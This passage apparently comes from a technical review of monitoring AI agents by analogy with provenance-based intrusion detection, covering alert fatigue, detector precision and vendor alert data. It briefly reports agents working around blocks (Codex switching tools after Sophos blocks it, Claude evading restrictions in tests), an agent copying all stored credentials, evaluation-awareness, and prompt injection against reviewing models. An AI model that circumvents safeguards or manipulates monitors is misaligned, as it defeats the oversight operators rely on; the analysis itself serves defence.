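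| Harmful behaviour looks different | The harmful action uses the same tools, in the same order, as legitimate work. | ARGUS allowed an agent's payment to an account that appeared only on a forged invoice. |
| People can act on the alerts | Someone causes so many false alarms that reviewers overlook the true one. | ProvFusion's false alarms rose from 9 to 34 as the 2023 attack grew stronger. |

A single attempt can violate several assumptions at once. Harm that builds up slowly can continue for longer than the records are kept and also become part of the baseline. An attack that fails to hide may still exhaust the people who review the alerts, so the rise in ProvFusion's false alarms matters even though it detected only two fewer malicious nodes.

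The premises also help identify which remedies are worth trying. Improving the model of normal behaviour can't make up for missing records, and even a perfect record won't help detect a harmful payment that looks exactly like the legitimate ones.

### Hijacked agents and self-directed misconduct

Nearly all measurements for AI agents concern agents that an outsider has steered or tried to steer. Prompt injection suits experiments because the researchers write the hidden instruction and therefore know which runs contain an attack. They can also let an opponent adapt, as in the rewritten attacks on ARGUS. Those results are better evidence about adaptive opponents than a test with fixed attacks would be, but they offer little support for baselines of normal behavior, because ARGUS checks whether the evidence supports an action, not whether the action looks normal.

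Self-directed misconduct is harder to study. Instructing an agent to misbehave and hide it tests how well the agent follows instructions, not whether it would misbehave and hide it unprompted. Researchers who wait for misconduct to occur naturally may get few cases, and they must find those cases without knowing where they are. Some datasets, such as Agent-Sentry's, also count self-directed misconduct as benign.

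Most of the evidence here therefore comes from incidents and from tests of related problems, such as ProvenanceGuard's tests on misunderstandings. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October don't show how often a model evades a monitor.

Harmful actions can go unnoticed among similar harmless ones, even when the agent conceals nothing. In the test that produced the false murder tip, filling in web forms was ordinary work, and the tip went unnoticed for more than two months. That delay is not evidence that Claude disguised the tip. To catch it, a monitor would have had to check whether anything in the run supported the claim, however normal the submission looked. Deliberate disguise is a different problem, and catching it would require evidence that the agent could not influence, such as a separate record of its actions.

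A model may also suspect that it is being tested. This is different from evading a monitor, because the suspicion may not change how the model acts. But if it makes the model behave better, researchers will find less misconduct in their tests than occurs in ordinary use, and a detector that performs well in those tests may not have been tested on the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

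## Alert fatigue and the scoring of detectors

The sixth premise of the argument for borrowing from host intrusion detection is that people can act on the alerts, and the field has a poor record on this. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts, and for years researchers scored detectors in ways that hid this. Tests of agent monitors have some of the same weaknesses, and coding agents are already setting off false alerts in ordinary security software.

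Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, describe alert fatigue as the point at which analysts stop responding to alerts because they receive so many each day. They cite a study by the security company FireEye in which most organisations received 17,000 alerts a week. More than 51% of the alerts were false, and the organisations properly investigated only 4%. In 2013, thieves took 40 million card records from the retailer Target. Its systems had raised many alerts, but similar alerts were common and the security team took these for false alarms.

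### Ten attacks in 10,000 runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and outsiders hijack 10 of them. A monitor catches 94.3% of the hijacked runs and wrongly stops 4.9% of the benign ones. Agent-Sentry's handwritten checks had these error rates on the public benchmark runs used to fit them. The monitor's daily output would be:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.943 ≈ 9
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.049 ≈ 490
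- precision: 9.43 / (9.43 + 489.5) ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 alerts are false, although the monitor is right about 95% of the time. The attack rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Hijacked runs per 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 943 | 441 | 68% |
| 100 | 94 | 485 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 490 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 490 | 0.2% |

Of the 670 benchmark runs, 544 contained an attack. With attacks this common, the same error rates give a precision of about 99%, so the benchmark results don't show how much precision falls when attacks are rare.

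In general, if *r* is the share of runs that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate,

precision = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

For half of the alerts to be true at the assumed attack rate, *f* would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one benign run in 1,060. That is about one-fiftieth of 4.9%.

Hassan and colleagues cite estimates that an analyst needs 10 to 40 minutes to investigate an alert. At 20 minutes each, the company's 499 daily alerts would take 166 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. The company could let the monitor stop runs without review, but then about 490 harmless tasks a day would fail.

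### NoDoze and rare histories

Hassan and colleagues' NoDoze ranks the alerts from an existing detector by how unusual their causes and consequences are. In their main example, a receptionist downloads malware that looks like a PDF reader, and it connects to other machines on the company's network. The computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic script, which also connects to another machine. The detector raises an alert for each connection. The two events look alike, but their histories are quite different, because one began with a program from an unknown website and the other with a script from the company's own software store.

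NoDoze compares such histories as follows:

1. It traces backward and forward from the alert to build a graph of what led to the event and what followed.
2. It looks up how common each event in the graph has been across the organisation. The measure is the number of times a program did this to this target, divided by the number of times it did the same kind of thing to any target. NoDoze counts an event only once per computer per day, so an attacker cannot make it look common by repeating it on one machine.
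3. It spreads the scores between neighbouring events and combines them into one score for the alert. A process started by a suspicious process therefore becomes more suspicious itself.
4. It ranks the alerts and shows the analyst only the most unusual part of each graph.

In the example, the malware made the computer's print service start a program that read and wrote many files. The print service had never done this anywhere in the organisation, so the alert ranked high. The technician's script ran routine commands, and its alert ranked low.

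Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Laboratories America over five days, during which they staged 50 attacks. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 were true and 314 false. With the cutoff set to keep every true alert, NoDoze dismissed 84% of the false ones. About half of the remaining alerts were then true, compared with one in seven before. The researchers estimated that this saved about 90 hours of work, assuming 20 minutes per alert. NoDoze also made the graphs much easier to read, shrinking the one for the receptionist's malware from 5,948 nodes to 19.

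NoDoze can also help when someone raises false alarms on purpose. In one staged theft, the thief set off three extra alerts to distract the investigators, and NoDoze ranked the alert for the theft itself first.

The 84% reduction is probably optimistic, because the researchers knew which alerts were true when they chose the cutoff. They also staged far more attacks than most companies would face in a week. Even if the full reduction carried over to the imaginary company's agents and no true alerts were lost, the company would still get 78 false alerts a day along with the 9 true ones, and precision would rise from 2% to 11%.

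Speed is another limit. NoDoze took up to 200 seconds per alert for 95% of its alerts, including the time to build the graphs. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Carbon Filter* that triage based on provenance can take more than a minute per alert. At one minute each, 17,000 alerts would take 283 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week, so an organisation would have to divide the work among several machines.

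Ranking by rarity also works only if harmful histories are rarer than harmless ones. An agent's history looks much the same whether it pays a forged bill or a genuine one, while a user's first request for a new kind of task may look very rare.

### Three ways to count malicious nodes

Low precision ought to be obvious when researchers test a detector. It often wasn't, because of how they decided which nodes were malicious. Bilot and Pasquier describe three common rules, which would have these effects on the office computer with the malicious download:

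| Rule | What counts as malicious | Effect on the office computer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | Everything within two steps of a node in the attack | The browser counts, and so does every website it contacted |
| Batch | A whole group of events, such as a few minutes' activity, if part of it belongs to the attack | Any other program that was running in those minutes counts |
| Source | Everything that descends from the attack's starting point | If the attacker took over the browser, all its later ordinary work counts |

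Using these rules, earlier studies labelled thousands of nodes as malicious where manual analysis found at most 123. Suppose an attack involves 50 nodes, which have 4,950 harmless neighbours. A detector that flags all 5,000 gets a perfect score under the neighbourhood rule, even though 99% of those nodes are harmless. Magic's F1 score falls from near-perfect under broad labels to close to zero under strict ones.

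*ORTHRUS* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues) proposes judging detectors by their quality of attribution, meaning how much effort an analyst must spend to investigate the output, find the attack's cause and consequences, and dismiss false alarms. The paper describes poor attribution as the main reason companies have been slow to adopt detectors with near-perfect published scores.

Their own detector, Orthrus, appeared in 2025 and aims to flag single nodes accurately. Like KAIROS, it predicts each event's type from the recent activity of the nodes involved and their neighbours, and gives the event a high anomaly score if the prediction is poor. It flags nodes that score higher than anything in a set of benign data held back from training, splits them into two groups by score, and keeps only the higher group. It then traces the attack path from those nodes.

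On six DARPA datasets, Orthrus flagged at least one node from every attack, even without tracing the attack's path, and raised fewer false alarms than the five detectors it was compared with. Jiang and colleagues report that it reduced the number of nodes an analyst must inspect by several orders of magnitude. But keeping only the higher-scoring group of nodes assumes that there is an attack to find. On a day without one, that group would consist of the most unusual harmless nodes.

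### Velox and the nine shortcomings

Velox, the detector that scores each edge using only the names at its two ends, came out of a wider comparison. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and tried many combinations of their parts, using more than 453 days of computing time. A simple neural network matched or beat the more complex designs on five of seven DARPA datasets and ran much faster.

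The comparison used attack detection precision (ADP). An attack counts as found once the detector flags at least one of its nodes. ADP is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks found against the precision at each alarm threshold. A detector that finds every attack with no false alarms scores 1. Suppose a dataset contains three attacks. A detector finds two without any false alarms, but finding the third requires a lower threshold, at which 75% of the flagged nodes are malicious. Its ADP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 ≈ 0.92.

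ADP suits the first stage of an analyst's work, when one reliable alert is enough to start an investigation. Finding the rest of the attack does not raise the score. ADP also averages over all thresholds, although an operator has to choose one in advance.

The researchers found nine shortcomings in the existing systems:

1. Most flag whole graphs or neighbourhoods, which leaves thousands of items to inspect.
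2. The usual measures do not show how many separate attacks a system found.
3. Researchers set alarm thresholds by hand, and the thresholds do not adapt to new data.
4. Researchers tuned their own systems carefully but not the ones they compared them with.
5. Results vary greatly between training runs with identical settings, and few papers measure this.
6. Some systems learned their numerical representations partly from the test data.
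7. Designs are complex, and their developers rarely compare them with much simpler ones.
8. The systems need too much computing power to cover a large organisation.
9. They are too slow to detect attacks as they happen.

Bilot and Pasquier think that better experiments or small design changes could fix the first six problems, but that the other three come from the architecture. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) present a framework with a common set of labels and tools for repeating training runs, so other researchers can now compare detectors on equal terms. *PIDSMAKER* recommends at least 100 gigabytes of memory for the smallest datasets and 500 for the largest.

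### A list of familiar names

In August 2026, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues went beyond Velox and tested a detector with no learning at all. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, they compared learned detectors with an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. They also built Theseus, a more complex neural network, to find out when complexity helps.

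They counted a process as malicious if it lay on a path between an attack's starting point and its final effects. They left out processes that the attack had influenced but that did not lead to those effects, since nobody could say whether flagging them was right. Each learned detector got an alarm threshold equal to the highest score in benign validation data, and the researchers averaged its results over five training runs:

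| Dataset | Allowlist: precision / F1 | Velox: precision / F1 | Orthrus: precision / F1 | Theseus: precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 42.9% / 0.021 | 88.3% / 0.007 | 60.0% / 0.005 | 0% / 0 |
| FiveDirections | 0.3% / 0.006 | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| Trace | 5.7% / 0.107 | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 | 6.7% / 0.008 |
| Theia | 17.7% / 0.273 | 14.1% / 0.097 | 0% / 0 | 60.5% / 0.251 |

The allowlist had the best F1 score on all four datasets, but its precision still shows the base-rate problem in real records. On Theia it wrongly flagged only 0.24% of benign processes, yet fewer than one alert in five was correct. On FiveDirections it wrongly flagged 0.14%, and only about one alert in 330 was correct.

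Velox's results on Cadets show why one measure is not enough. Its ADP there was 0.870 and most of its alerts were true, but it found well under 1% of the malicious processes. An analyst would learn that something was wrong and then have to find nearly all of the attack by other means.

Orthrus's precision on Cadets averaged 60% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. This is possible only if three runs had 100% precision and two had 0%, so a paper that reported a single run could have presented either figure.

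Theseus did best on Theia, where lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value raised its F1 score from 0.251 to 0.623. However, the researchers found this threshold using the test data, which an operator could not do. Guerra and colleagues link the good result to the quality of the records. In Theia, 87% of the descriptive fields, such as file paths and command lines, contained a value. In Cadets, only 24% did, and nearly 225,000 processes shared 130 different command strings, which leaves a complex model little to learn from.

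These findings add to earlier doubts about how realistic the DARPA datasets are. If a list of program names can score about as well as neural networks on these datasets, a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise malicious behaviour. The many false alarms that Xiao and colleagues found on a real user's computer suggest that detection is harder in ordinary use.

Guerra and colleagues do not recommend the allowlist as a defence, because it misses any attack that uses familiar programs. It would therefore be almost useless against a hijacked agent, which usually does harm with the tools its user gave it.

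### The same questions for agent monitors

Tests of agent monitors also contain far more attacks than an operator should expect. Half of the scenarios in TaintBench contain real influence from an outside source, and 39% of the runs in Agent-Sentry's dataset are attacks. A test needs enough attacks to measure how many the monitor catches, but the precision measured in such a test does not apply to normal use.

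The number of benign runs limits what a test can establish about false alarms. The public benchmarks in the Agent-Sentry study supplied 126. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the imaginary company would get more than 200 false alerts a day. To show that the rate was below 0.09%, the level required for half of the alerts to be true, researchers would need about 3,200 benign runs, similar to the company's own, with no false alarms.

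Many teams have written both the monitor and its test. NeuroTaint's designers wrote TaintBench's scenarios, a language model generated most of TraceAegis's test traces, and AgentLoupe's evidence consists of two staged cases. Self-built tests are reasonable for a new field, but a team that designs its own harmless runs may leave out odd but legitimate behaviour that it did not think of, and such behaviour is the most likely to cause false alarms.

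The choice of what to count can be as misleading for agent monitors as the labelling rules were for host intrusion detectors. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls. If errors are independent, a run with 20 harmless calls has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). A paper that counted calls would report a false positive rate of 1% for this monitor, and one that counted runs would report 18%.

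Tests on replayed runs may also undercount alerts. A live agent may respond to a block by trying another approach and setting off another alert, so one harmless task can produce several.

Published tests also give little information about who would review the alerts. A security analyst would recognise a dangerous command but not know whether the user had asked for it, and the user may not recognise the danger. Anthropic's logs already contained the false murder tip, and even a high-precision monitor would not have helped unless somebody was responsible for reading its alerts.

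### Coding agents and ordinary security alerts

Companies' existing security software already raises alerts about AI agents, without a special monitor. The best figures come from Intezer, which sells automated alert review and therefore has an interest in showing that there are too many alerts for people to handle. Its report *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from its customers, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) related to AI tools and agents. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

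Intezer sorted the AI-related alerts by what had actually happened:

| Category | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | A coding agent's installer sets off a ransomware rule |
| Risk | 5.8% | An agent runs with its permission prompts switched off |
| Attack | 0.02% | A phishing email uses the name of an AI company |

About 15 of the alerts came from attacks, and none of these involved a company's own agent acting for an attacker, so the alerts had zero precision for detecting hijacked agents. High severity ratings did not help identify them either. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all critical alerts, which were triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment.

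The alerts in the risk category most resemble self-directed misconduct. One agent copied every password and key stored on a Mac into a temporary file to get a single access token. No attacker was involved, and the agent was doing its job, but any program that could read the file could have taken them all. Fishbein worries that analysts will overlook cases like this among the noise.

Intezer made these classifications itself, so an attack its analysis missed would count as noise. The growth may reflect wider use of agents rather than more alerts per agent.

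Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes the same problem using another vendor's records, from Windows computers over one week in June. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of Sophos' blocks on activity started by agents, measured by the number of machines affected. In one case, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download an installer from Python's official website. Sophos blocked the tool it used, so Codex tried variations of the command and then switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. Attackers who have broken into a computer behave much the same way, and so did Claude when it worked around restrictions in Anthropic's tests.

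Sophos argues that some of its rules need adjusting for agents but that others should keep firing, such as those that detect reading a browser's stored passwords, which is risky whoever does it. Sophos reports shares without totals, so its figures do not show how often agents cause alerts.

A third vendor, CrowdStrike, counts signals before anyone has judged them. According to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, the company processed an average of 14 million signals a day in the year to June 2026 and sent customers about 36,000 alerts over that year, or roughly one for every 140,000 signals. AI agents caused 2.5 signals for every one caused by a person, a ratio that Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates to the first quarter of the year. The ratio is compatible with Intezer's 0.43% because CrowdStrike compares agents with people on the computers it monitors,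 before filtering, whereas Intezer's figure is a share of finished alerts of every kind, including suspicious emails.

### What Microsoft Defender shows an analyst

Fishbein points out that if a computer did something suspicious without its user's knowledge, it used to mean an attacker had probably taken it over. This clue is now less useful because agents run commands under the user's name, so an analyst must first find out whether an agent did it.

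Microsoft's security platform, Defender XDR, is meant to supply that information. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that the platform covers agents built with several Microsoft services, other companies' agents that use Microsoft's development kit, and some agents that run on users' machines. Each agent that a company manages through Microsoft gets its own identity, with a named owner, a record of sign-ins and a risk score. An analyst can therefore tell the agent's activity from its owner's and knows whom to ask about it.

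For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, Defender inspects each tool call before it runs. It can block a suspicious call and raise an alert. The built-in rule only records what it finds, and Scalzi recommends adding one that blocks. Companies can also let analysts see extracts from the user's conversation with the agent, which may show whether the user asked for the action.

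Defender's coverage of agents on users' machines is at an earlier stage. As of November 2026, it was available only in a test version and supported four products, including Claude Code and Codex. Defender gets its information from connection points that each agent's developer provides. Where an agent has none, Defender can inspect its network traffic instead. The first method again raises the question of whose record to trust, because it depends on the suspected agent's own software.

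Knowing which agent acted and what the user said should shorten each investigation, but it does not reduce the number of false alerts. A company that turns on blocking needs to find out how often Defender stops legitimate work.

### Language models as first reviewers

If people cannot read all the alerts, a language model could read them first. Intezer's customers already commonly let software make the first decision. Intezer's automated system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to an analyst, passed 5.4% to a person, and marked the rest for later attention.

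*OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) uses a language model to turn a detector's output into a report that an analyst can read. The detector learns how each type of node normally behaves and collects unusual nodes into connected groups. Unlike Velox, it ignores file names and addresses, because an attacker can easily change them. The system lists each group's events in chronological order, and the language model summarises them, picks out suspicious files and addresses, and assigns the events to stages of an attack. It then combines the summaries into one report and adds context from the graph.

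A language model can invent details, so OCR-APT divides the work into small tasks and checks the result of each before starting the next. A check against the records can catch an invented file name, but it is much harder to check whether a real file had the role the report gives it. Checking what the model wrote also cannot reveal what it left out. In the comparison with ANCHOR, OCR-APT's report left out more than half of the known traces of an attack.

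Aly and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.96, slightly above the 0.945 of Flash, a detector that uses names and addresses. These scores measure only detection, not how accurate the reports are or whether they help analysts make better decisions.

A model that closes alerts needs to be more reliable than one that explains them, because nobody reads an alert after it is closed. Suppose a reviewing model received the imaginary company's 499 daily alerts, dismissed 90% of the false ones and kept 90% of the true ones. People would have 57 alerts to read, of which 8 or 9 would be true, so precision would rise from 2% to about 15%. But the model would dismiss roughly one real attack a day. An attacker might get more attacks dismissed through prompt injection, since the reviewing model has to read text from the suspicious run, and that text could contain instructions that manipulate it.

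In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that software should have stronger evidence before it closes an alert. In that 2023 attack, intruders hid malicious code in a business phone program that carried its maker's valid digital signature. Intezer also relied partly on a valid signature when it classed alerts about Anthropic's installer as noise. That conclusion was very likely right, but the same reasoning would have cleared the 3CX program.

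Closing alerts because they are rated low-severity can also miss real incidents. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, which draws on more than 25 million alerts, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. On users' computers and servers, the share was nearly 2%.

A company could check its reviewing model by having people read a random sample of the alerts the model closed. This would be slow if attacks were as rare as in Intezer's data. If 0.02% of the closed alerts were real attacks, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 alerts to expect to find one attack.
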